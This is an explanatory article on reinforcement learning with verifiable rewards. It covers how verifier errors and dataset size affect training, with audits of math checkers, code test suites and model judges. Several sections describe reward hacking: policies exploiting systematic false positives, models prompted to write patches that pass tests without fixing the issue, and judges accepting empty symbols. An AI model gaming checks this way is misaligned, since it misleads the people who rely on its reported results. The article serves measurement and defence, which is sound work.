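# Verifier quality and dataset size in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

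## What do verifier strength and data volume mean?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program or another model can check. The model attempts a problem, the checker accepts or rejects the attempt, and training makes accepted attempts more likely. The tasks are usually mathematics problems with a known final answer or programming problems with tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the name and used a verification function in place of the reward model that earlier methods trained on human preferences. The method spread after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the company DeepSeek used it to train a reasoning model on mathematics, code and logic problems.

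Anyone planning a reinforcement learning run with verifiable rewards has to pay for both the verifier and the problems, and it isn't obvious where the money is better spent. "A better verifier" and "more data" can each mean several things, and the differences show up within a single training step.

### One training step

In an old puzzle, a hundred passengers board a plane with a hundred assigned seats. The first has lost his boarding pass and sits in a random seat. Everyone after him takes their own seat if it is free and a random free one if it isn't. The problem is to find the chance that the last passenger gets her own seat, which is 1/2. In a training set, the text of the puzzle is the prompt and "1/2" is the answer key.

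*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides the training step into four parts: sampling, scoring, normalization and update. The policy (the model under training) generates several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. The verifier then extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with an answer key, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the program against a set of tests.

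The third part turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout did than one should have expected. PPO, the older standard algorithm and the one behind *Tulu 3*, trains a second network to supply that expectation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average reward of the group itself. For a group of G rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout i is

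$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Finally, the update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a verdict on the last line also raises or lowers the probability of all the reasoning above it. Practical versions also limit how far one update can move the policy, and many add a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

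With rewards of 0 and 1, a rollout's advantage depends only on whether the verifier accepts it and on the share $a$ of its group that the verifier accepts. The formula gives every accepted rollout an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-a)/a}$ and every rejected one $-\sqrt{a/(1-a)}$.

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for the plane puzzle and two of them are correct. A perfect verifier accepts a quarter of the group, so the two correct rollouts get +1.73 each and the six incorrect ones get −0.58 each. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Dividing by one less than the group size gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and reward diversity, among the things that affect the estimate.)

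If all eight rollouts in a group get the same verdict, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that such groups are common even with a correct verifier.

### When the verdict is wrong

One of the six incorrect rollouts starts with a plane that has only two passengers, correctly finds a chance of 1/2 for that case, and then concludes that for a hundred passengers it must be 1/100. A verifier that searches the whole text for "1/2" accepts this rollout, which is a false positive. Three rollouts now count as successes and get +1.29 each, while the other five drop to −0.77. The update reinforces the wrong rollout as strongly as the two correct ones. It also reinforces the correct ones less than before, because success appears more common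 in this group.

A verifier can just as easily reject a correct answer. One of the correct rollouts ends in "0.5" rather than "1/2", and Gupta and Joshi use this same pair to point out that a verifier that matches strings may not recognize equal answers. If it rejects that rollout, the rollout's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, the same as the wrong ones, and the other correct rollout's advantage rises to +2.65. That rise is mostly due to a smaller standard deviation in the denominator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that groups with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong have a low standard deviation and therefore larger advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the same error would raise the accepted rollout's advantage only from 0.75 to 0.875.

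Both of those mistakes happened in the comparison between response and key, but the key itself can also be wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward through a function, is_equivalent, that compares the response with the reference answer. Even a flawless function gives the wrong reward if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose the key for the plane puzzle reads "1/100". The verifier rejects both correct rollouts, and the one that concluded 1/100 now gets +2.65. Someone has to correct the key, because a better comparison function won't help. Proofreading every key in the dataset still wouldn't fix the trouble with "0.5".

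For code, the boundary between the checker and the answer key is less clear. A test suite that misses an edge case accepts faulty programs, and Gupta and Joshi group the suite with the checker in their diagram of where errors enter the loop. But fixing the suite seems more like fixing a bad answer key, because someone has to write new reference material for that particular problem.

### Measuring the errors

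The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Youden's index combines them:

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

Put differently, J is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct response minus the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdict carries no information about correctness, and below zero it points the wrong way. How these values govern learning over many steps is a matter for theory, but the plane puzzle already gives a feel for them:

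| Verdicts on the eight rollouts | Advantages, two correct rollouts | Advantages, six incorrect rollouts | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | +1.73, +1.73 | −0.58 each | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One false positive | +1.29, +1.29 | +1.29 once, −0.77 five times | 1/6 | 0 | 0.83 |
| One false negative | +2.65, −0.38 | −0.38 each | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Wrong key, one rollout matches it | −0.38, −0.38 | +2.65 once, −0.38 five times | 1/6 | 1 | −0.17 |

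The two middle rows each contain one wrong verdict out of eight, so the two verifiers are equally accurate. Their J values differ because the false negative rejects one of only two correct rollouts, while the false positive accepts one of six incorrect ones. The average advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of an incorrect one by 2.31 in the clean case, by 1.72 after the false positive and by 1.51 after the false negative. By that measure, the false negative did more harm to this group. But only the false positive trained the policy to repeat a mistake, which this measure doesn't show.

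Audits of verifiers often report precision and recall instead. Recall is 1 − FNR. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, which depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier has an FPR and an FNR of 10% each. If the policy gets half its answers right, 90% of accepted responses are correct. If the policy gets one answer in ten right, precision falls to 50%, even though the verifier hasn't changed. So a high precision measured on a strong model's answers may not hold for a weak model or on harder problems. Recall doesn't account for false positives, so a verifier that accepts everything has perfect recall but a J of zero.

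All of these rates also depend on how "correct" is defined. Most studies count a response as correct if its final answer is right. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a choice, and that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive.

### Errors the policy can learn from

J counts all false positives equally, but they don't all affect the policy in the same way. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separate random from systematic errors. Among responses that are equally correct or incorrect, a random error does not depend on the prompt or the response's content. Researchers usually simulate random errors by flipping the reward with a fixed probability. A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or response, so it recurs whenever that property does. In their experiments on decimal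 arithmetic, Egashira and colleagues built some verifiers that reject correct answers written in a certain format and others that accept any response containing a chosen word.

The distinction between random and systematic error matters because the policy changes during training. Random errors give the policy no pattern to learn, so the FPR and FNR stay the same. Systematic errors depend on some property of the response, so both rates can change as the policy learns to avoid or produce that property. For example, if a verifier wrongly rejects "0.5", the policy can avoid this false negative by writing fractions. A verifier that accepts any text containing "1/2" is more worrying, because a policy that learned to list many candidate answers could earn reward across many prompts, and the FPR would rise as it did so more often.

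Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive "exploitable" when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A loophole that the policy never triggers doesn't qualify, even if a human could easily use it, because the policy gets no reward from it.

The training reward rises whether the policy is solving problems or exploiting the verifier's errors, so researchers need a second measurement to tell which is happening. Egashira and colleagues use the "oracle reward", which is the average score a ground-truth verifier gives the policy's outputs and isn't used to update the policy. They could compute it because a program can check arithmetic answers exactly. In most domains where people worry about verifier quality, a trustworthy oracle is expensive or doesn't exist.

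Verifier strength includes how often the verifier errs, in which direction, and whether the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn, so a single number can't describe it. It also has to be stated for a particular domain, since measured error rates for the same kind of verifier differ a great deal between, say, school mathematics and general science.

### Three quantities called "more data"

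A claim that more data helps RLVR could be about the number of distinct prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt, or the total number of samples with all repeats counted. These can move independently. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the total number of rollouts as

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

where $B_p$ is the number of prompts in each batch, n the number of rollouts per prompt and M the number of updates. The size of the prompt set, D, does not appear in this equation. They vary it separately. A team could multiply C by a hundred without collecting one new problem, and Cheng and colleagues did sweep n from 8 to 2,048 on fixed sets of five or six thousand prompts.

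*Tulu 3* shows that the number of rollouts can far exceed the number of distinct prompts. Its full set has 29,946 distinct prompts, but one group of experiments ran about 100,000 rollouts over 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, or roughly 13 passes through the same material. The size of that dataset could fairly be given as seven thousand or a hundred thousand, and the two figures would lead to quite different conclusions about how much data the method needs.

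*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines total data volume as the number of unique prompts times a reuse factor. This total counts how many times the policy is given a prompt, but not how many rollouts it generates each time, so comparing it with C requires multiplying it by the group size.

The number of distinct questions can be unclear even for a well-documented run. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question for 10,400 steps. That makes 332,800 question presentations and about 5.3 million rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* says training lasted 1.6 epochs (passes through the dataset), which implies about 208,000 distinct questions. But the paper's table of reinforcement learning data lists only about 80,000 reasoning prompts. The table may describe a different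 stage of training.

The three quantities also interact with the verifier in different ways. Each new prompt brings a new key, which may be right or wrong. The verifier checks extra rollouts on an old prompt against the same key, using the same comparison, so sixteen rollouts on the misprinted plane puzzle all get compared with 1/100. Extra rollouts do increase the chance of finding something to learn from. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one correct rollout about a third of the time, and a group of 64 does so about 96% of the time. Repeating a prompt later in training produces different rollouts because the policy has changed, but the key stays the same.

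Adding distinct prompts takes labour to find problems and establish their answers, while adding rollouts or repeats takes computing time. Strengthening the verifier may take either. A larger judge model needs computing time to read every rollout, and better tests or corrected keys usually need people. The practical question is how spending a fixed budget on a better verifier, or on more data in any of the three senses, would affect the trained model's accuracy as measured by an oracle.

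## How often do verifiers err, and does accuracy carry over between domains?

Whether a better verifier is worthwhile depends partly on how inaccurate the existing ones are. Researchers have audited programs that compare answers in mathematics, test suites for code, answer keys, and language models acting as judges. Rule-based checkers in mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject very roughly one correct answer in ten. The other kinds are harder to summarize because their error rates vary a lot with the subject, the difficulty of the problems, and the model whose answers they check.

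### Rule-based checkers

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a fairly short rule-based program for checking the mathematical answers of Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model. The program takes the answer that appears after the reasoning and parses it with the Math-Verify library. If the parsed string is identical to the key, the answer passes. Otherwise, the program uses the library to test whether the two expressions are mathematically equal. The model's developers checked samples by hand and found that two older checkers wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected more answers than Math-Verify did. They warn that Math-Verify can still fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers.

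Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often such checkers fail. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, collected 8,000 responses from several models, and had GPT-4o label each response as matching the key or not. Two people then labelled 1,000 examples independently and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). On responses from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, three popular checkers had a precision of about 0.99 or higher on all four sets. Their recall was lower, and it fell much further on a fifth set of problems from general science:

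| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average, mathematics | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The best of the three verifiers in mathematics rejects 7% of correct answers there and 53% in science. The ranking also changes, with Qwen-Math doing better than Math-Verify on the science problems. The labels record only whether a response agrees with the answer key, so these figures leave out any errors in the keys.

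The rejected answers are often clearly correct. In one problem, about the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross, the answer key is $C_n^4$, and the verifier rejected the equivalent $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. Another rejected response gave 45° where the key had π/4. *TinyV* (2025), which proposes a small model to catch such errors, lists rejections over even smaller differences, such as "f(x)=2x" against a key with spaces in it, or an interval ending in ∞ where the key has +∞.

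A verifier's accuracy depends partly on its settings. Gupta and Joshi summarize an audit by Xin (2026), which tested checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of them. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on inputs it was supposed to handle. The 53.8% figure isn't an estimate of recall during training, because a policy doesn't write answers in the same proportions as the audit. But the audit suggests that a team could improve its verifier considerably just by changing a setting.

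Xin also found a systematic false positive in one checker, which accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, presumably because it tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand. That tolerance is sensible for measured quantities but not for counting problems, where off-by-one errors are very common.

### Error rates and base rates

*TinyV* also contains an audit of about 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of them were correct. This is a share of the rejected responses, whereas the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) roughly equate the two in a figure caption in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, where they write of false negatives "reaching 38% rates". If the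 checker never accepts a wrong answer, 38.5% corresponds to an FNR of 63% when the model is right half the time and 16% when it is right 80% of the time.

Huang and colleagues guessed at random which of the responses rejected by Math-Verify were correct. The precision of these guesses, which approximates the share of rejected responses that were correct, was between 0.07 and 0.24, depending on the problem set. By this rough comparison, 38.5% is high but plausible, and the gap could be due to the checker, the problems or the models' success rate.

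The same issue affects precision. Write p for the share of responses that are correct. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For a verifier with an FPR and an FNR of 10% each, the policy's success rate matters for the rejected responses as well as the accepted ones:

| Policy's success rate | Accepted responses that are correct | Rejected responses that are correct |
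|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 97% | 31% |
| 95% | 99% | 68% |

When the policy succeeds 5% of the time, it produces 19 wrong answers for every right one. The verifier accepts a tenth of the wrong answers and nine tenths of the right ones, so about two thirds of the answers it rewards are wrong. Restoring precision to 90% at that success rate would require cutting the FPR from 10% to about 0.5%. At the high-success end of the table, nearly all accepted answers are correct, and most rejections are mistakes. A policy that improves during training moves down the table, so an auditor who checks accepted answers early on and rejected answers later will find many errors both times.

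This is also a reason to be careful with the 0.99 precision of rule-based checkers. At a recall of 0.88, that precision implies an FPR of 1.3% if 60% of the responses are correct, but 8% if 90% are correct. The responses in the table of checkers came from a strong model on problems it could often solve, so the FPR could be higher than the precision figures suggest.

### Test suites

The best-known audits of code verifiers are of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch, and the benchmark uses the project's tests to check whether the patch fixes the issue. Researchers also train models on environments with the same design, so the benchmark's faults are a fair guide to what can go wrong in training.

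*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. An audit of hard tasks will find many such faults, because models keep failing tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, which makes those tasks look hard. If every other task were sound, the roughly 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-bench Pro, were broken.

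Rajan looked for the opposite error. He gave a language model the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' own fix (the "gold patch"), and asked for patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. He compared each patch that passed with the gold patch, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. In 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22.4%), a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the gold patch. One of these patches set the necessary variables only for the exact file names that appeared in the test.

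The comparison with the gold patch turned out to be necessary. An earlier version of the paper put the rate at 28.6%, but on three of the 14 tasks the supposed cheat was the real fix. The rate also depends heavily on the attacker. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found patches that passed but behaved differently from the gold patch on 57.8% of the same tasks, or 32.0% if it couldn't see any of the gold patch. Not every difference is an error, since a bug can have several valid fixes. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes gives rates of 8.2% for the first attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one.

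These numbers give the share of tasks for which someone who tried could find a wrong patch that passes. They are not FPRs, because most incorrect patches to the same tasks might still fail. Rajan also studied what models submit when nobody asks them to cheat, using patches that had already passed their tests. Other researchers had used 5,016 of these patches to train a coding agent. He ran 873 of those that differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% gave a different result on a case that the issue describes. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. Accounting for a second reviewer's disagreements, the plausible range is 6.4% to 10.5%. The corresponding figure was 5.4% for patches from R2E-Gym, another training environment, and 2.3% for a sample of rewarded attempts that Nvidia released. No person labelled any of these cases, so any systematic errors by the reviewing models also affect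 the figures.

The measured error rate on a benchmark called DeepSWE depends heavily on the definition of an error. Of 1,344 passing patches by leading models, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of all the passing patches. Rajan treats 0.9% as a lower bound. A separate audit called TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. TestJack writes new tests for the stated requirements and keeps those that the reference passes, which seems closer to Rajan's first count than to his third. The true share is probably between 0.9% and 43.5%, a nearly fifty-fold range.

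Tests can be repaired, but the work is slow and often leaves errors. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the cheats he had found, but 61.9% of them failed on the gold patch, so they would have replaced a false positive with a false negative. One repair run cost $3.60 in model fees and appeared to fix 9 of 11 tasks, but when he ran the new tests, they had fixed 2 of the 8 that needed it. For SWE-bench Pro, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks, about 50 minutes each. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version and still found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 23 of them.

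### Answer keys

There is less evidence about wrong answer keys, and much of it comes from work with other aims. According to figures collected by Gupta and Joshi, errors affect about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset that marks individual steps of mathematical reasoning, and 62% of the annotations in a sample of problems that ask for a database query. Another group of researchers, who needed wrong labels for an experiment, collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong. They found that 16.4% of these answers were correct and had been marked wrong because the key was incomplete or the comparison with it failed.

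These rates come from very different material, so they can't be combined into a typical error rate for keys. The last one also includes checker errors, and it covers only cases where the model and the key disagreed. Both kinds of error are concentrated in those cases, so the rate across a whole dataset would be lower.

In code, a reference can be correct and still not fit the question. Among the training patches that Rajan examined, the reviewer considered 91 of the differences harmless, and in 15 of those the model's patch followed the written issue more closely than the reference fix did. In Nvidia's data, Rajan found two tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work that the developers had bundled into the same change, so a patch that ignored the issue got full reward.

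### Model judges

A language model that reads both the response and the answer key can match equivalent answers such as 45° and π/4, but the usual worry is that it will also accept incorrect responses. Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of the items and wrongly accepted none. The model judge wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly accepted 33.6%.

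Those percentages are shares of all 500 items, so the judge's FNR and FPR must be higher. At least 33.6% of the answers were incorrect, so at most 66.4% were correct, and the judge rejected at least 24% of the correct ones. By the same reasoning, it accepted at least 40% of the incorrect ones. J can't be above 0.04 however the 500 answers divide into correct and incorrect, so this judge is hardly better than a coin flip. Mistaking 16.2% and 33.6% for the FNR and FPR would give a J of 0.50 and make the judge look quite usable.

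Judges can be far more accurate than this. Huang and colleagues tested a general model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same responses as their rule-based checkers. Its precision was 0.98 or more and its recall was 0.88 to 0.95, about the same as Math-Verify's. The best small model trained specifically to check answers reached a recall of 0.96 to 0.98. But most of those responses were easy to check. On the ones that Math-Verify had already rejected, where a judge would be most useful, Qwen2.5-7B's average precision was 0.84 and its recall was 0.51, so it missed about half of the correct answers.

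Some judges lean towards rejecting. In a test that Gupta and Joshi cite, AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics solutions, had an FPR of only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct responses. The wrong answers in that test were right answers that had been artificially corrupted, which may make them easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

Accuracy on ordinary responses is also weak evidence of accuracy on strange ones. On problems from DeepScaleR, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a precision of 0.98. When Huang and colleagues replaced the answers with empty symbols such as "{" on problems from the same set, it accepted 44.4% of the replacements. This test doesn't show whether a policy would ever discover such a trick during training, but an audit that uses only normal answers can't detect the weakness.

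### Results across subjects

Two benchmarks for judges are both called VerifyBench. The one by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, covers mathematics, chemistry, biology and physics at the level of university courses and academic competitions. A reasoning model answered each question, and human experts decided whether its answer agreed with the reference. Accuracy here is the share of verdicts that match the experts' when the judge reads the whole response and can reason at length before deciding:

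| Judge | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C (trained to verify) | 82.8% | 96.2% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| general-verifier (trained to verify) | 68.8% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 85.4% | 92.6% | 84.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (general) | 81.1% | 85.3% | 62.2% | 95.4% |

These judges are about equally accurate in physics, but not in other subjects. In chemistry, general-verifier is 21 points behind xVerify-9B-C. In biology, Qwen2.5-32B isn't much better than a judge that rejects everything, which would score about 55% if biology has the same mix of labels as the whole benchmark. The biology figures are less certain than the others because the paper describes about 1,000 questions per subject, but its percentages fit a biology set of about 249. Even so, the 28-point gap between the best and worst judges in biology is much larger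 than the sampling error on 249 questions, which is around 3 points.

Mathematics is the hardest subject for both judges trained to verify, and the second hardest, after biology, for the two general ones. This counts against the idea that verification is basically solved in mathematics and difficult only elsewhere. A smaller judge, xVerify-3B-Ia, recognized 93% to 99% of the correct answers in the four mathematics sets of Huang and colleagues, but only 57% of those in the mathematics section of Li and colleagues, so "accurate in mathematics" is too broad a description to be of much use. In the first study, the judge compared a short extracted answer with the key, and GPT-4o supplied the labels. In the second, it read a full response, thousands of tokens long on average, and people supplied the labels. I suspect the problems matter as well as the format, but the two studies differ in too many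 ways to separate the causes.

The other VerifyBench, by Yan and colleagues, varies the difficulty of its items. According to Gupta and Joshi, general language models lose about 20 points of accuracy on the hard ones, while the best systems lose about 8. They also cite a comparison in which the same weak judge, measured against a panel of frontier models, had 10.3% false positives on medical grading rubrics and 19.8% on scientific ones.

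### Why accuracy doesn't transfer

Part of the explanation is that "equal" means different things in different subjects. In mathematics, 43 and 43.0 are the same number, so a checker should accept either. But if the task is to transcribe a label that reads "43", then "43.0" is wrong. A numerical comparison would accept it, while an exact string match would correctly reject it. The better checker for mathematics is therefore the worse one for transcription, and testing on mathematics problems alone would not reveal this.

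Notation causes a related problem. Rule-based checkers cover only the equivalences that somebody wrote down, which are mainly algebraic, but science answers also involve units and names. A chemistry checker has to treat NaCl and sodium chloride as the same substance, and Li and colleagues told their annotators to accept common names as well as systematic ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor recall on general science to answers that are more diverse and less structured. A model judge may have learned these equivalences in training, but then its accuracy depends on how well it learned the subject, which would explain why the same judge can be accurate in physics and inaccurate in biology.

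A verifier's accuracy can depend on problem difficulty even within one subject. A judge without an answer key more or less has to solve a problem to check it, so harder problems are harder to check. Zhou and colleagues measured this in *Variation in Verification*. In the figures that Gupta and Joshi give, such a verifier rejected 0.6% of correct responses in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest, so an average over the whole set would not describe either group.

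A verifier's accuracy also depends on which model writes the answers. Math-Verify had an average recall of 0.92 on the two strongest reasoning models that Huang and colleagues used, clearly lower than on the weaker ones. Their explanation is that strong models solve complicated problems that weak models fail, and the answers to those problems are more likely to take a form that the rules don't cover.

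Without an answer key, the change can be much larger, and it goes in the more dangerous direction, toward accepting wrong answers. As the generator got stronger in the work by Zhou and colleagues, the verifier's FPR, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83%, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more plausible. Gupta and Joshi regard a similar decline for verifiers with a key as a hypothesis, since the evidence comes mainly from this verifier, which had no key and was not being used to train a policy.

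A decline like that could easily go unnoticed, because precision can rise while J falls. Suppose the FNR stays at 10% while the generator's success rate rises from 50% to 90% and J falls from 0.58 to 0.07. The verdicts become almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but precision rises from 74% to 91% because the generator produces so few wrong answers.

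## In theory, can more samples average out a verifier's errors?

In theory, more samples can average out a verifier's random errors, just as averaging many readings reduces the noise from a poor measuring instrument, although the extra samples can take a lot of computing power. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, because more samples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

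### Random errors in a single update

Write $r^*$ for the reward that a perfect verifier would give and $\tilde r$ for the reward that the policy actually receives. If errors are random, the verifier accepts every incorrect response with probability FPR and every correct one with probability 1 − FNR. Gupta and Joshi combine both cases in one equation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

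Every response's expected reward includes the constant FPR, whether or not the response is correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which contains the same constant, so the constant cancels. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, this leaves $J(r^*-p)$ on average, which is J times what a perfect verifier would have given. Under these assumptions, and with J above zero, the errors shorten the average update without changing its direction, although Cai and colleagues call the gradient from noisy rewards biased.

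GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes this slightly. Equal error rates pull the share of accepted rollouts towards one half. This raises the standard deviation most on prompts that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails, so those prompts lose more influence than they would from the factor J alone.

A smaller update is harder to distinguish from the noise of individual rollouts, so an imperfect verifier needs more rollouts to average that noise out. The number needed can be estimated with a theoretical derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose half the rollouts are correct and the FPR and FNR are equal. The verifier then accepts half the rollouts whatever its error rate, so each rollout has a weight of +1/2 or −1/2 in the update. The errors leave the noise almost unchanged but shrink the signal by a factor of J. Averaging n rollouts divides the noise by √n,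 so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to J√n, and matching a perfect verifier takes 1/J² times as many rollouts.

At other success rates the scatter depends on the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts, $a = \mathrm{FPR} + Jp$, and the multiplier becomes

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\cdot\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}$$

| FPR and FNR, each | J | Extra sampling, policy right 50% of the time | Extra sampling, policy right 5% of the time |
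|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times | 17 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 127 times |

So a 10% error rate is cheap to average out on problems of middling difficulty, and rather less cheap on hard ones.

The number of extra samples needed also depends on whether the errors are false negatives or false positives. Suppose a verifier has J = 0.5 and the policy solves 5% of the problems it attempts. If all the errors are false negatives, the verifier rejects half of the correct rollouts, and the policy needs about twice as many samples as with a perfect verifier. If all the errors are false positives, it accepts half of the wrong rollouts, which make up 95% of the total, and the policy needs about 21 times as many. These two figures are reversed for problems that the policy solves 95% of the time. For hard problems, then, J alone is a poor guide to how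 many samples are needed, and false positives are the errors to remove first.

Someone who knows the error rates can correct the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) constructs a "surrogate reward" that equals the true reward on average. For an accept-or-reject verifier, it is $(\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR})/J$. This correction restores the update to its full length but multiplies the scatter by the same factor, so the number of samples needed stays the same. In GRPO, the correction has no effect if the same error rates apply to the whole group, because standardizing the rewards cancels both the subtraction of FPR and the division by $J$.

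### Random errors over a whole run

Rad and colleagues model what happens over many updates. They take one prompt and track w, the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. A single adjustable number, the logit, controls w. The average update to the logit is proportional to $w(1-w)$ times the gap in average advantage between correct and incorrect rollouts, because a policy whose rollouts are nearly all right or nearly all wrong has little to compare. Moving the logit then changes w by a further factor of $w(1-w)$, because probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly respond. With random errors the gap in advantage is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Multiplying these together gives

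$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, w falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, w has no tendency to move. If J is negative, w rises towards 1 and training destroys whatever ability the policy had.

Since any positive J leads to the same end point, Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the "rate, not fate" of training. They give the example that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. (A formula in the paper has the ratio of speeds upside down, as 1/J, but the equation and the example both imply J.)

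The model requires only twice as many steps, while the table shows a fourfold increase, because the model follows the average update, as if each group were infinitely large, and so leaves out sampling noise. In a real run, doubling the steps makes up for the shorter updates but also lets twice as much sampling noise accumulate. Matching a clean run in both progress and noise takes twice as many steps and twice as many rollouts per step, or four times as many rollouts in total.

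"Rate, not fate" also understates how large the delay can be. Rad and colleagues derive that w eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect verifier, but only in proportion to 1/t if the verifier has any false negatives, so the noisy run falls further and further behind. For a policy that starts at 50% and a verifier with 10% errors each way, their equation implies that the noisy run takes about 2.3 times as many steps as the clean one to get w down to 1%, and about 6 times as many to get it down to 0.1%. On a fixed budget, this would look very much like a lower final accuracy. Their training runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't test the end point.

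The equation also helps explain why one kind of error can do more harm than the other at the same J. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, where the policy was wrong most of the time, a verifier with only false negatives gave better results than one with only false positives. They connect this to the 1/t² law, but that law predicts better results with only false positives. The σ in the denominator seems like a better explanation. At J = 0.3 and a success rate of 13%, close to where their policy started, false negatives make σ much smaller than false positives do, so the equation predicts that learning is more than twice as fast with false negatives. This advantage disappears when the policy is right half the time, and reverses above that.

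All this assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that the error rates depend only on whether the response is correct, that updates are small, and that the policy generates fresh rollouts for each update. The policy must also start with some chance of being right, because if w is exactly 1, no rollout is ever correct, and neither a better verifier nor more steps will change that.

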